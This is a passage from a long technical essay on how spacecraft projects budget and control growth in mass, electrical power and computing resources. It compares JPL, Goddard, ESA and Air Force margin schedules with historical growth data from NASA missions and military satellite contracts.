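The forecast is then about 686 kg, which leaves a margin of 34 kg, or 5.5 percent of the current basic mass, still in the green range. But this forecast is an average, and the spacecraft will either need the 20 kg of shielding or not. If it does, basic mass rises to 640 kg and the margin falls to about 4.8 percent, which is yellow, even if the shielding needs no growth allowance. If all three threats occur and the brackets stay heavy, the margin falls below 1 percent. The chance of that is about 3 percent if the changes are independent, though on a real spacecraft they often aren't.

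A project can also count the same growth twice by listing it as a threat. If the structure's allowance already covers stiffer panels, listing them as a threat makes the mass forecast too high. The project has to assign each expected change to either the allowance or the list, and that choice matters more as the margin shrinks.

Keeping the list up to date takes some work on a large vehicle. *Using PHP/MySQL to Manage Potential Mass Impacts* (Hager, SAWE, 2010) describes one solution, a searchable web database that tracked threats and opportunities for the upper stage of NASA's Ares I rocket and could produce reports automatically. The Space and Missile Systems Center requires a threat list for Class A and B missions, where it accepts the least risk, but the list is optional for Classes C and D.

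### The control board and the release of margin

When a subsystem needs more mass than the project allocated to it, many projects have a mass properties control board decide what to do. The Aerospace Corporation expects the board to include a chair and co-chair, the programme's chief engineer, the leads for mechanical and electrical systems, the mass properties engineer and the customer. Having the customer on the board prevents the contractor from quietly redefining the margin.

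ISO recommended in 2007 that the board have the authority to order design changes that save mass, after weighing the effect on cost, schedule and performance. It also recommended that board members attend every design review, when a heavy bracket exists only as a drawing and is fairly cheap to change. The board can also audit the mass database and may catch an allowance that someone has trimmed to make the margin look better.

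The board's most important power is probably setting allocations, the maximum masses that subsystems may reach. Suppose the battery team has an allocation of 50 kg and the battery's predicted mass rises to 56 kg. The team can look for 6 kg of savings, or the board can take 6 kg from a subsystem that has more than it needs. Otherwise, the board can raise the battery's allocation by drawing on the vehicle's margin. Only this last option uses margin, and the people responsible for the whole spacecraft decide whether to take it.

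Engineers don't need this kind of permission to use growth allowance. When a drawing adds the expected clamps and stiffeners, the responsible engineer moves the mass of those parts from the allowance to the basic mass, and the rest of the vehicle isn't affected.

JPL also has a mass reserve, which higher-level managers keep for changes of scope and other unforeseen needs. If a project has an allowable mass of 720 kg and gives its subsystems limits totalling 690 kg, its managers hold a reserve of 30 kg. JPL lets a project count its own reserve towards the required margin, but not one held by the launch company, because the project can't decide to use that one. Goddard tells its engineers not to use the word "reserve" for mass margin.

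Using released margin for extra hardware may also require more propellant. The Space and Missile Systems Center bases propellant mass on predicted dry mass, while JPL requires enough for the full allowable mass. With the engine and manoeuvres in the first section's example, a spacecraft that grew from 642 to 720 kg would need about 71 kg more propellant. A JPL project would already have planned for this, but an Air Force project that had loaded propellant only for the predicted mass could have room for 78 kg of extra hardware and too little propellant to manoeuvre with it.

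### What a yellow or red grade sets off

The Air Force schedule doesn't set a fixed response for each colour. Karpati and colleagues describe agreed thresholds that trigger stricter monitoring or mass reduction when a project crosses them. A project could reasonably use yellow to trigger closer monitoring and red to trigger mass reduction, but it has to write those responses into its own control plan.

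The Space and Missile Systems Center is stricter about the board and requires Class A projects to set one up if their margins are unacceptable or unassessed. The buyer decides whether this requirement applies to Class B projects, and it is optional for Classes C and D. Under the Aerospace Corporation's checklist, reviewers look for a board from the earliest phase, which seems wiser because a board that first meets after a red grade has to learn the design while trying to fix it.

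ISO's 2007 edition recommended a rigorous mass reduction programme when margin is too small, with its own budget because removing mass is usually expensive. It also advised keeping a record of earlier weight-saving ideas. If a supplier's equipment is too heavy, the project can meet regularly with the supplier until they solve the problem or run out of options. The contract can also include rewards and penalties tied to the specified mass.

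JPL has the most detailed procedure for projects that miss a required margin. A project with a plan to comply by the next milestone doesn't need a waiver. It reports the shortfall before the review and presents the plan to the review board. Without such a plan, it has to request a waiver and justify the risk. A standard waiver needs approval from nine people, including the project manager, JPL's chief engineer and independent technical authorities for engineering and safety. A streamlined waiver needs approval from four. If the approvers disagree, the associate director for flight projects decides.

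Under this procedure, the project with the 660 kg design would have to remove about 23 kg of basic mass to reach JPL's 5 percent at the critical design review, but the requirement drops to 2 percent at the system integration review. If the predicted mass of 712.8 kg proved correct and the remaining allowance had fallen to 2 percent by then, the project would need to save only about 7 kg to comply. Its managers might be tempted to promise the smaller saving and wait. That would work only if the forecast were right, and the 160 kg the design has already gained is a reason to doubt it.

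JPL's percentages are based on past experience, and JPL doesn't claim that they will cover every problem or that every project will use them up. It wants them to prompt a discussion when a project team thinks this experience doesn't apply, for example because the team is building a copy of an earlier spacecraft.

### Why Goddard holds the margin for unknowns centrally

Goddard expects each subsystem's predicted mass to stay within its allocation. If the prediction goes over, the subsystem's team has to tell the project and start working on the problem. Goddard assigns the extra margin for "unknown unknowns" to the mission as a whole, reasoning that one shared pool can be smaller than separate margins for every subsystem.

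A simple calculation shows how much mass a central margin can save. Suppose each of the example spacecraft's six subsystems has an independent 20 percent chance of an unforeseen problem that adds 30 kg. Dividing the 78 kg margin equally would give each subsystem 13 kg, which isn't enough for even one problem, so the spacecraft would stay within those shares only if no subsystem had a problem. The chance of that is 26 percent. Held centrally, the same 78 kg could cover any two problems, and the chance of having no more than two is 90 percent. Giving every subsystem its own 30 kg would cover everything, but it would take 180 kg, most of which the spacecraft would probably never need.

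Real problems aren't always independent, since a heavier instrument can make the structure heavier too. This makes large total increases more likely, so the central margin will run out more often. Even then, the central margin covers every case that equal shares of the same total would cover, because if every subsystem stays within its 13 kg, the spacecraft must stay within 78 kg.

Separate margins can also make the vehicle heavier even if nothing goes wrong. Karpati and colleagues give the example of a telescope with a basic mass of 1,000 kg and a predicted mass of 1,250 kg, held up by struts weighing 20 percent of what they support. The struts should be sized for the predicted mass, so they should weigh 250 kg. If the telescope team also had a private margin of 150 kg, the strut designer might size them for 1,400 kg, and they would weigh 280 kg. The spacecraft would then carry an extra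 30 kg of struts for growth beyond the forecast. With a central margin, the struts stay at 250 kg, though the project may have to strengthen them later if the telescope needs the extra mass.

The growth allowances stay with the individual parts, since engineers expect to use them and pooling wouldn't make them any smaller.

A shared margin also creates political problems, because a subsystem team that asks early may get mass that a more careful team needs later, and a team that fears refusal may hide spare mass in its own estimate. This is one reason for the board to compare requests with the threat list before releasing any mass.

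ESA instead requires the system margin to be clearly visible in the mass budget and spread evenly over the dry mass of all the spacecraft's modules. Spreading the margin probably suits an early study of a mission with several modules, such as a lander and its carrier, because each module has some room to grow before anyone knows which will need it. But it loses part of the advantage of a single pool unless the project can move mass between modules later.

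Karpati and colleagues describe an exchange on which the project for Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe, let instrument teams trade payload contingencies much like shares. A team with spare mass could trade it to one that was short, which gave teams a reason to reveal spare mass instead of hiding it.

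## How electrical power growth is budgeted

Engineers give electrical power the same kinds of allowance and margin as mass, but the supply of power shrinks over time, while a launcher's capacity usually doesn't. Radiation and repeated heating and cooling degrade a solar array's cells, so it produces less power each year, and a battery holds less charge as it ages. Demand also varies as the spacecraft turns instruments, heaters and transmitters on and off, so the same design can have power to spare in cruise and too little during a landing. JPL therefore counts falling supply and larger conversion and wiring losses as power growth, along with rising demand.

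Extra power also creates extra heat. Nearly all the power a spacecraft uses ends up as heat, apart from what its antennas transmit, and the spacecraft can shed that heat only by radiating it into space. A radiator's output rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a shaded radiator at 300 K would warm to about 317 K if it had to shed 25 percent more heat without getting larger. If the electronics can't tolerate the extra 17 degrees, the project needs a bigger radiator, which adds mass.

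Very cold instruments have less room for error, so they get their own heat margins. For systems that run below −70°C, JPL requires cooling capacity to exceed the estimated heat load by 50 percent at the conceptual design review and by 25 percent by the final tests. ESA also starts from 50 percent in early studies, but it prefers a detailed analysis. In that analysis, engineers vary electrical heat by 30 percent either way and the performance of the insulation blankets by 50 percent. Afterward, the heat load on a cooler that can remove 1 W must not exceed 0.85 W, including uncertainties.

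### Sizing the supply for the end of the mission

Suppose a spacecraft has an estimated demand of 800 W and a solar array that produces 1,000 W at launch but will lose a fifth of its output during the mission. The 20 percent margin at launch will be gone by the end of the mission, when the array produces 800 W, even if demand never grows.

The array has to produce 1,250 W at launch to deliver 1,000 W at the end of the mission. The spacecraft therefore starts with 450 W to spare, or 36 percent of its supply, but ageing will remove 250 W of that. This is why Goddard measures power margin against end-of-life capacity, and why ESA requires arrays and batteries to meet the full demand, including all margins, at the end of life.

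JPL's growth allowances exclude ageing because engineers have already subtracted its effect from the end-of-life supply. JPL has a separate allowance for design changes that reduce the supply, such as thicker cover glass or fewer solar cells on each panel. Each project also has to work out which cases drive its design, instead of assuming that the end of the mission is the hardest. These cases may include launch, a landing or the burn that puts the spacecraft into orbit.

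The power budget depends on a good forecast of how the solar array will age. Goddard Space Flight Center recommends testing sample panels in the conditions the mission will meet, because small changes in parts or manufacturing can have unexpectedly large effects. If the finished array sits in storage for more than two years, engineers should measure its output again before launch.

### The schedules, and a 1,000 W supply

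Goddard calculates power margin as:

Power margin (%) = (available power − estimated demand) / available power × 100

The minimum falls at the end of each project phase. Phase A includes the system requirements review, Phase B the preliminary design review, and Phase C the critical design and system integration reviews. Phase D runs to launch. For a spacecraft with 1,000 W available at the end of its life, the schedule works out as follows:

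| End of | Margin above | Estimate below | Growth that would use up the supply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concept studies (Pre-Phase A) | 25% | 750 W | 33% |
| Phase A | 20% | 800 W | 25% |
| Phase B | 15% | 850 W | 18% |
| Phase C | 10% | 900 W | 11% |
| Phase D | 5% | 950 W | 5% |

In the early rows, the last column is larger than the margin because the two percentages have different denominators. A 20 percent margin on 1,000 W is 200 W, which is 25 percent of the 800 W estimate.

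JPL sets its minimum power margins as percentages of the basic load, the current estimate of demand before any growth allowance. The minimums are 25 percent at the mission definition review, 15 percent at the preliminary design review, 12 percent at the critical design review, and 10 percent at both the system integration review and launch. For an 800 W load, JPL's initial 25 percent and Goddard's 20 percent at the end of Phase A both equal 200 W, but JPL requires its 200 W on top of an allowance for expected growth.

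AIAA's *Electrical Power Systems for Unmanned Spacecraft* (2007) uses yet another denominator, the load with growth included. JPL acknowledges the mismatch and accepts it so that it can calculate its power and mass percentages the same way.

Both centres keep some power margin at launch, although their required mass margins fall to zero. The dry mass of a finished, weighed spacecraft no longer grows, but its operators may still need more power than the designers planned. Goddard applies its final 5 percent to critical operations, cruise and safe mode, a minimal state the spacecraft enters in an emergency. A spacecraft short of power during science observations can run its instruments in turn, but in safe mode it has already turned off nearly everything it can.

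As with mass, ESA adds power margin in two layers. It adds at least 5, 10 or 20 percent to the estimate for each conventional electronic unit, then at least 20 percent of the resulting total for the whole spacecraft. If every unit is new, the supply has to be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the basic estimate, so a 1,000 W supply could support a basic estimate of about 694 W. If every unit is off-the-shelf, the factor is 1.05 × 1.2 = 1.26, and the same supply could support about 794 W.

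### Does Goddard's estimate already include growth?

ESA and JPL both state that their system margins are added to unit-level growth. Goddard is less clear. Its 2025 rules define basic and predicted mass in detail, but for power they give only the formula and don't define "estimated". Goddard does describe its mission-level margins in general as an addition to expected growth, which suggests that engineers should include growth in the estimate before adding the margin.

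The older revision G of the same rules suggests the opposite. There, NASA Goddard described the margins as totals of contingency plus reserve and let each project decide how to split them. Only the dry-mass row had a note that the estimate included an amount for immature items. Goddard later rewrote the mass row around the growth allowance but left the power percentages unchanged.

I lean towards the older meaning, in which the estimate leaves out unit-level growth and the margin has to cover all growth, though the evidence is thin. The choice changes how much growth the budget allows. If the 800 W estimate leaves out growth, demand can rise by 25 percent before it uses up the 1,000 W. If the 800 W already includes a 20 percent allowance, the basic estimate is only 667 W and can grow by 50 percent.

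The next table applies each rule to a spacecraft made entirely of new units, with a basic estimate of 800 W at the end of Phase A. JPL lets each project set its growth allowance by judging maturity and past trends, so the JPL row uses ESA's 20 percent. The row also leaves out conversion losses and any reduction in supply. The last column shows what would remain if demand grew by 42 percent, to 1,136 W. That is the average growth in the records of past programmes examined in the next section.

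| Rule | Calculation | Supply needed | Left after 42% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goddard, growth not in the estimate | 800 / 0.8 | 1,000 W | −136 W |
| ESA | 800 × 1.2 × 1.2 | 1,152 W | 16 W |
| JPL | 800 + 160 + 200 | 1,160 W | 24 W |
| Goddard, growth in the estimate | 960 / 0.8 | 1,200 W | 64 W |

If the estimate leaves out growth, even Goddard's 25 percent margin for concept studies would be too small, because absorbing 42 percent growth requires a margin of about 30 percent of capacity. The other three results pass narrowly. Some programmes also grew more than the average, and a spacecraft only 2 percentage points above it would use up ESA's 16 W.

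The answer also depends on the point from which the 42 percent growth is measured. If most of that growth happened before the end of Phase A, a project would have less left to absorb after that.

Aircraft designers have used a much simpler rule. *AFGS-87219B Appendix A*, guidance for U.S. Air Force aircraft, recommends generating capacity of at least twice the maximum continuous load of the first production aircraft, unless something more important prevents it. In Goddard's terms this is a 50 percent margin. It has to cover both growth during design and equipment added over decades of service.

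### When the average hides a shortage

A power margin compares supply and demand at one moment or in one operating mode. Many spacecraft use more power than they generate for short periods, then recharge their batteries. For these spacecraft, JPL applies the same percentages to energy, which is power multiplied by time.

A spacecraft with a steady supply of 1,000 W might repeat a ten-hour cycle, using 700 W for nine hours and 1,900 W for one hour of observations. Each cycle, it would generate 10,000 watt-hours (Wh) and use 8,200 Wh, leaving an energy margin of 1,800 Wh, or 22 percent of demand, if the estimates need no growth allowance.

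But during the busy hour, the battery must supply 900 Wh. If it holds 1,200 Wh, its charge drops to 25 percent. That would break a project rule that the battery must never fall below 30 percent, even though the energy margin for the whole cycle looks healthy. JPL gives the example of NASA's Europa Clipper, whose long, quiet orbits of Jupiter are interrupted by short, intense flybys of the moon Europa.

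JPL therefore adds a margin on the battery's state of charge. The lowest expected charge must stay at least 10 percentage points above the permitted minimum until engineers have measured the loads and tested the battery, and 5 points above it afterwards. These figures apply to missions with fewer than 5,000 charging cycles. In the example, the charge could not drop below 40 percent at first, so the spacecraft would need a 1,500 Wh battery.

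The battery has to cover any growth in load during the busy hour, because the supply is already at its limit. If the 1,900 W load grew by 10 percent, the battery would have to provide 1,090 Wh instead of 900 Wh, an increase of 21 percent, and the 1,500 Wh battery would drop to 27 percent charge. Longer observations can also drain the battery further, even if the load stays at its estimate, so JPL asks projects to account for growth in how long each activity lasts and lets them choose the method.

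A new heater needs a switch and wiring as well as spare power. JPL requires 30 percent spare switches and circuits, including the cables and connector pins, when detailed design begins, so that engineers can make a late addition without redesigning the power electronics.

### Processor and memory margins

Flight software also uses limited processor capacity and memory, and its needs can keep growing after launch because operators send updates to fix faults or add functions. Goddard recommends leaving 50 percent of average processor capacity unused at the software requirements and preliminary design reviews, 40 percent at the critical design review, and 30 percent at launch. The same figures apply to working memory and to permanent memory that operators can rewrite in flight. The launch margin is zero for memory they can't rewrite, because its contents won't grow.

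The software team should start a discussion when it reaches these levels. Goddard gives more weight to how engineers obtained a figure than to the project phase. A team that has reused most of its code and measured the code's size could fill 80 percent of its unchangeable memory by the preliminary design review without causing concern.

JPL requires a larger margin of unused computer capacity than Goddard at the start and a smaller one at the end. Its margin is 75 percent when it selects the computer, 60 percent at the preliminary design review and 20 percent at launch. According to NASA's software handbook, JPL starts with such a large margin because unprecedented missions often need many more functions than their designers first planned. Software that uses 25 percent of the computer at selection could use 80 percent at launch, or 3.2 times as much, and still comply. Under Goddard's schedule,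 processor use could rise from 50 to 70 percent, or 1.4 times as much.

In early studies, ESA requires at least half the memory to stay free and limits peak processor use to half of capacity. A peak limit is stricter than the same limit on average use, because a processor that averages 50 percent may still run at full capacity for short periods. Goddard covers those periods with a separate margin on deadlines. If the processor must respond within 50 milliseconds and engineers expect it to take 20, the margin is 60 percent. The required minimum falls from 50 percent at the requirements review to 10 percent at launch.

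## What past programmes show about the size and timing of growth

On average, NASA's science missions have grown by more than the allowance and margin the American standard recommends at the start of a project. Much of that growth came early, and by the later reviews the recommended figures roughly match the average remaining growth. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one of NASA science missions and one of American military and intelligence satellites.

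### Ten NASA missions

Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008), in *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*, followed ten science missions that NASA launched between 2000 and 2007. Seven had won a competition for funding, and NASA had assigned the other three directly to its centres. For each mission the researchers took the best estimate of mass and power at the start of preliminary design, with no growth allowance, and compared it with the figures at later milestones. These are the averages:

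| By | Mass growth | Power growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preliminary design review | 19% | 17% |
| Critical design review | 31% | 31% |
| Launch | 43% | 42% |

The usual guideline at the time was a 30 percent reserve for both. That would have limited the 500 kg spacecraft to 650 kg, but average growth would have taken it to 715 kg.

A reserve equal to the average growth would be too small for about half of all missions. The standard deviation of growth was 19 percentage points for mass and 38 for power. If growth follows a normal curve, a 30 percent mass reserve is enough for only about a quarter of missions, and a reserve large enough for four out of five would be about 59 percent for mass and 74 percent for power. These figures are rough because ten missions are too few to show how common extreme growth is. The average is also uncertain, with Freaner and colleagues giving a 90 percent confidence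 interval of 33 to 53 percent for mass.

A 2010 paper by Thompson and colleagues, cited in Charoenboonvivat's *Preliminary Framework for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (2025), found that 30 percent of historical programmes exceeded a recommended total of 32.5 percent. On the same normal curve, about 70 percent of missions like NASA's ten would exceed that total. The two results are hard to reconcile, although a different mix of vehicles or a later starting point could explain much of the gap.

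Growth in these ten missions may also be smaller than usual, because all of them reached launch and sponsors tend to cancel overweight projects.

Growth differed widely between the parts of a spacecraft:

| Part | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruments | 33% | 67% | 155% |
| Structure and mechanisms | 7% | 60% | 142% |
| Thermal control | −11% | 60% | 220% |
| Power | −9% | 53% | 103% |
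| Attitude control | −14% | 23% | 58% |
| Propulsion | −69% | 17% | 69% |
| Communications | −43% | 6% | 76% |
| Data handling | −37% | 6% | 100% |

The 2006 AIAA standard allowed 20 to 30 percent growth for electronics, far more than the average growth in communications and data handling. It allowed 25 percent for structure, less than half of how much structures actually grew. A project that followed the standard could therefore have held too much allowance for electronics and too little for structure. Instruments grew most on average. Bitten and Shinn (2014), in *Historical mass, power, schedule, and cost growth for NASA science instruments*, describe them as typically the least mature part of a mission, because each must do new science while spacecraft building has become a mature industry.

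### Twenty-one satellite contracts

MacKenzie and Burgess used records from 21 contracts of the National Reconnaissance Office and the Department of Defense, from 1980 onwards. Six were new competitions, eleven were follow-ons awarded without competition, and four were demonstrations. The researchers compared the mass of units, such as an electronics box or a battery, at contract award and at the end. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's growth from its hardware type, the share of its design that is new and the type of contract.

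For units with an entirely new design, the model gives these percentages:

| Hardware | Competed | Demonstration | Follow-on | AIAA allowance, 2006 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Structures and mechanisms | 89 | 51 | 46 | 25 |
| Battery | 82 | 47 | 43 | 25 |
| Harness | 82 | 47 | 43 | 60 |
| Solar array | 82 | 47 | 43 | 30 |
| Thermal control | 75 | 51 | 29 | 25 |
| Propulsion | 73 | 43 | 38 | 25 |
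| Electronics, under 5 kg | 69 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Electronics, 5–15 kg | 43 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| Electronics, over 15 kg | 36 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

Growth exceeded the AIAA allowance in 23 of the 27 comparisons. As in the NASA missions, structures did much worse against the standard than most electronics.

Some of these figures are not fully independent. Batteries, solar arrays and harness have the same growth as each other in each of the three columns, presumably because the model treats them as one group. The lower harness figures for follow-ons and demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that AIAA's 60 percent is too high. In every row except thermal control, the competed figure is 1.8 to 1.9 times the follow-on figure, which suggests that the model applies a single multiplier for competition, one that is based on six contracts.

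The researchers also had to drop 550 of their 1,218 units. The largest group of these, 245 units, appeared in only one of the two lists. A box that engineers added after contract award increases the spacecraft's mass, but it has no starting mass to compare with. The table therefore covers only growth in units that were present from beginning to end.

### The 500 kg spacecraft again

The example spacecraft started with a basic mass of 500 kg, a predicted mass of 642 kg and an allowable mass of 720 kg. If all its parts are new and grow as the model predicts, its final mass depends heavily on the type of contract:

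| Item | Basic mass (kg) | AIAA prediction | Follow-on | Demonstration | Competed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Structure | 200 | 250 | 292 | 302 | 378 |
| Electronics | 100 | 125 | 123 | 126 | 143 |
| Battery | 40 | 50 | 57 | 59 | 73 |
| Solar array | 60 | 78 | 86 | 88 | 109 |
| Harness | 40 | 64 | 57 | 59 | 73 |
| Propulsion | 60 | 75 | 83 | 86 | 104 |
| **Total** | **500** | **642** | **698** | **720** | **880** |

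As a follow-on, the spacecraft uses its whole allowance and 56 kg of its 78 kg margin but stays within the limit. A demonstration spacecraft would finish almost exactly at the limit.

The competed spacecraft ends up 160 kg over. Its structure accounts for nearly half the growth, but the total would have been 752 kg even if the structure had gained only the 25 percent AIAA allowed. With the engine and manoeuvres from the first section, the excess hardware would also need about 145 kg more propellant.

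### Changed requirements

The comparison is arguably unfair to the AIAA percentages, because the satellite records include requirements that customers refined or added after contract award, while a growth allowance covers only in-scope changes to the design. MacKenzie and Burgess acknowledge this difference and consider allowable mass the closest equivalent to their final masses, because it includes the margin for refined requirements.

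This is a good reason to compare the results with 720 kg instead of 642 kg. At 720 kg, follow-ons pass and demonstrations barely pass. For the competed spacecraft to pass too, the customer's new requirements would have to account for 160 kg of its 380 kg growth, or 42 percent.

That share seems high, at least for the NASA missions. Only one of the ten, the technology demonstrator EO-1, gained an instrument after it started, and it also dropped three planned technologies. Two others, CloudSat and Dawn, dropped instruments. Freaner and colleagues found that an index of complexity rose in nine of the ten missions, but mass and power are among the inputs to that index, so it would have risen somewhat even if the requirements had stayed the same.

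A larger group of 40 NASA missions also provides indirect evidence. *Using Historical NASA Cost and Schedule Growth* (Bitten, Emmons and Freaner) divides their cost and schedule growth into internal and external causes, and *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (Bitten, 2008) gives the breakdown as percentages. These work out to 23 missions with internal causes only, eight with external causes only, four with both and five with no growth. Ten of the twelve missions with an external cause had trouble with the launch, which leaves two for all other external causes, including new requirements. These figures describe money and time, so they can't settle the question for mass.

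On the other side, Bitten, Freaner and Emmons (2010), in *Optimism in early conceptual designs and its effect on cost*, studied 20 missions and attributed part of their cost and schedule growth to systems that had changed substantially since the first concept. This supports the reply only where a team changed a system because the customer asked for more, not because the first design wouldn't have worked.

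Better records could separate the two. *Weight Growth* (Mathews, 1994) proposed dividing satellite weight growth into out-of-scope growth and two kinds of in-scope growth. Neither MacKenzie and Burgess nor Freaner and colleagues split their growth figures this way.

The distinction matters much more in a contract dispute than at launch, because the rocket has to lift a new camera no matter who asked for it. In the first section's example, the mission limit was 30 percent above basic mass, including the customer's reserve. Average growth of 43 percent would exceed that limit even if the contractor had met every obligation.

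### Growth comes earlier than the schedule assumes

MacKenzie and Burgess also compared the timing of growth with the AIAA schedule, which has the same totals for allowance and margin as the Air Force's green grades. They used satellite-level records from 15 National Reconnaissance Office and Air Force programmes, which only partly overlap with the 21 contracts. The next table shows how much of the total was left at each milestone. The last column gives the same figures for NASA's ten missions, counting from the start of preliminary design.

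| Milestone | Share of schedule elapsed | AIAA schedule | 15 programmes | Ten NASA missions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| System requirements review | 7% | 90% | 78% | – |
| Preliminary design review | 22% | 70% | 48% | 56% |
| Critical design review | 39% | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| Launch | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

At the preliminary design review, a project that follows the AIAA schedule still has 70 percent of its original allowance and margin, but the 15 programmes had only 48 percent of their growth still to come. MacKenzie and Burgess therefore call the schedule conservative, though they consider its starting total too small.

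The two errors partly cancel. The next table compares the AIAA total with the average growth still to come at each milestone, as a percentage of the mass at that milestone. For the ten missions, this growth is calculated by dividing the average final mass by the average mass at the milestone, so 1.43/1.19 gives 20 percent growth after the preliminary design review.

| Milestone | AIAA allowance plus margin | Growth to come, ten missions |
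|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 30% | 43% |
| Preliminary design review | 21% | 20% |
| Critical design review | 12% | 9% |

From the preliminary design review onwards, the standard total roughly covers the average growth still to come. A project that started with too little can still run short, because its mass limit is fixed. Suppose the 500 kg spacecraft starts with only the standard 30 percent, which sets its limit at 650 kg. If it grows like the average mission, it weighs 595 kg at the preliminary design review and has 55 kg left, or about 9 percent, when the schedule calls for 21 percent. By the critical design review it weighs 655 kg, 5 kg over its limit.

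With the 720 kg limit, the same spacecraft would have 21 percent left at the preliminary design review, 10 percent at the critical design review, and 5 kg at launch.

A project can estimate its total growth from its early growth, using the share of growth that past programmes had usually reached by the same stage. On the curve from the 15 programmes, 52 percent of a spacecraft's eventual growth has occurred by the preliminary design review, so one that has gained 20 percent by then is on course for about 38 percent in all. Individual missions vary widely around the curve, so the result is better used as a warning than as a prediction.

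### Exponential decay

The figures from the 15 programmes are close to an exponential decay, in which the growth still to come shrinks by the same fraction in each equal stretch of time:

Share of growth remaining = e^(−3.5t)

Here t is the fraction of the schedule that has passed. The formula gives 78 percent at the requirements review, 46 percent at the preliminary design review and 26 percent at the critical design review, all within about two percentage points of the recorded values. The remaining growth halves with every fifth of the schedule, which makes sense if engineers settle the largest unknowns first.

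NASA's cost analysts found the same shape. Plumer and Elliott (2013), in *Probabilistic Mass Growth Uncertainties*, measured 46 instruments for which NASA had data at every milestone they needed. They found this much growth between each milestone and launch:

| Measured from | Lower quartile | Median | Average | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Concept study or requirements review | 3% | 39% | 38% | 59% | 185% |
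| Preliminary design review | −1% | 12% | 14% | 27% | 118% |
| Critical design review | 0% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 33% |

Their fitted curve for average growth is:

Growth still to come = 40.5% × e^(−2.19m)

The maturity score m is 0 at the start, 0.6 at the preliminary design review, 0.8 at the critical design review and 1 at launch. Because m doesn't measure time, the 2.19 can't be compared with the 3.5 above. For an instrument that is 50 kg at the preliminary design review, the curve predicts another 11 percent of growth, to a final mass of about 55 kg.

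An analyst can use the curve at any date instead of waiting for the next milestone. Plumer and Elliott also apply the decay to the whole range of possible growth, so the range narrows as the average falls. By the preliminary design review, the predicted range has narrowed too much. The curve lowers the upper quartile from 59 percent at the start to about 16 percent, but the records show 27 percent. The curve also never reaches zero, so it still predicts growth of about 4.5 percent at launch, when engineers have already weighed the instrument.

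The 38 percent average is well below the 67 percent for instruments in the ten missions, although both come from NASA's project records. The two groups may not have started from equally early estimates. *Life Cycle Cost Growth Study* (Freaner, 2011) gives an even higher figure of 77 percent for average payload mass growth after the preliminary design review. This is probably a labelling mistake, since the same presentation gives 77 percent as the payload's cost growth over the same period.

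MacKenzie and Burgess cite further work by NASA's cost analysts, from 2012 to 2014, which found that spacecraft grew by 30 to 50 percent on average between the requirements review and launch, and instruments by 30 to 40 percent. AIAA's total at that review is 27 percent, so these larger, newer data sets also show that it starts too low. In 2020, NASA engineers estimated that the agency could add about 40 more spacecraft to its mass growth database. That would be a much better basis for setting percentages than ten missions.

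### Reused hardware

MacKenzie and Burgess and the older NASA records both show that reused designs grow, though less than new ones. In the satellite study, contractors had listed 181 units as needing no new design. Engineers eventually modified most of them, and most of the modified units got heavier. No more than about a fifth of the 181 got lighter.

Whole vehicles show the same pattern. According to JSC (1976), a report from NASA's Johnson Space Center, the Mercury capsule grew by about 30 percent during development. Gemini, a second-generation vehicle based on Mercury, still grew by about 18 percent. The Apollo command module, which needed new technology to travel to deep space and back, grew by more than 50 percent. These figures leave out growth before the main contract, because few projects had documented it properly.

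The American standards expect reused hardware to grow very little. The satellite with mostly reused hardware, described in the section on depletion schedules, had a 12.4 percent allowance and a 9 percent margin. If it grew by the same percentage as Gemini, it would finish with about 3 percentage points to spare, which is close for a design whose main attraction was low risk.

On a new mission, a reused unit may need a different connector or thicker shielding, and some of its original parts may no longer be on sale. Bitten lists optimistic heritage assumptions among the technical causes of cost and schedule growth at NASA. A project could guard against such assumptions by classifying a reused unit as modified until someone has checked it against the new mission's loads, temperatures and radiation.

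### Optimism in competitive bids

For the same share of new design, competed satellites grew almost twice as much as follow-ons. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest two possible reasons. Follow-on contractors have built similar hardware before, and they have less need to "buy in" by bidding an unrealistically light or cheap design to win the work.

The data can't fully separate the effects of experience and competition, because most of the experienced contractors didn't have to compete. Growth in demonstrations was usually only about a tenth higher than in follow-ons, even though demonstration hardware is often unfamiliar. This hints that experience isn't the main reason for the difference in growth, but there were only four demonstrations, and customers may have treated their requirements differently.

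Competition can produce low estimates even when every bidder is honest. Suppose five teams design a spacecraft that will weigh 700 kg when built, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 70 kg. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 619 kg. If the customer always picks the design with the lowest estimate, the winner will grow by about 13 percent on average, because the customer has picked the largest underestimate. Real customers also weigh cost and scientific value, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

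Freaner believes that deliberate optimism adds to growth. He says proposers are in "marketing mode" and are likely to bid up to the cost cap or the available budget, whatever the mission will need. He recommends that they show the actual mass and power of relevant subsystems on earlier missions. He also suggests large rewards for teams that keep to their first budget and schedule. He is less hopeful about larger cost reserves, because he expects costs to soon exceed them.

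The evidence from NASA on whether competition increases cost growth is mixed. Bitten shows that average cost growth in the Discovery programme, a competition for planetary missions, rose over successive selections to more than 40 percent. He thinks competition may have pushed teams towards more aggressive designs. However, the National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) lists findings from earlier studies that competed and directly assigned missions had similar percentage cost growth, and that cost growth was not correlated with how NASA had acquired a mission. Directly assigned missions may also have had optimistic estimates, since their supporters still had to persuade NASA to pay for them.

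### Distributions instead of fixed percentages

Because growth varies so much, some engineers prefer to estimate it as a range with probabilities. MacKenzie and Burgess designed their model to give the 20th percentile, average and 80th percentile of growth for each unit. A project that wants an 80 percent chance of staying within its limit can then budget for the 80th percentile instead of adding a margin to the average.

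Freaner and colleagues suggest that cost estimators use a triangular distribution for the mass growth of structures, with a minimum of 21 percent, a most likely value of 60 percent and a maximum of 142 percent. The 60 percent is the average from the ten missions. Because the triangle extends further above its peak than below it, using that average as the peak raises the mean to 74 percent, which adds 28 kg to the forecast for a 200 kg structure. Estimators would have to choose a lower peak to match the record.

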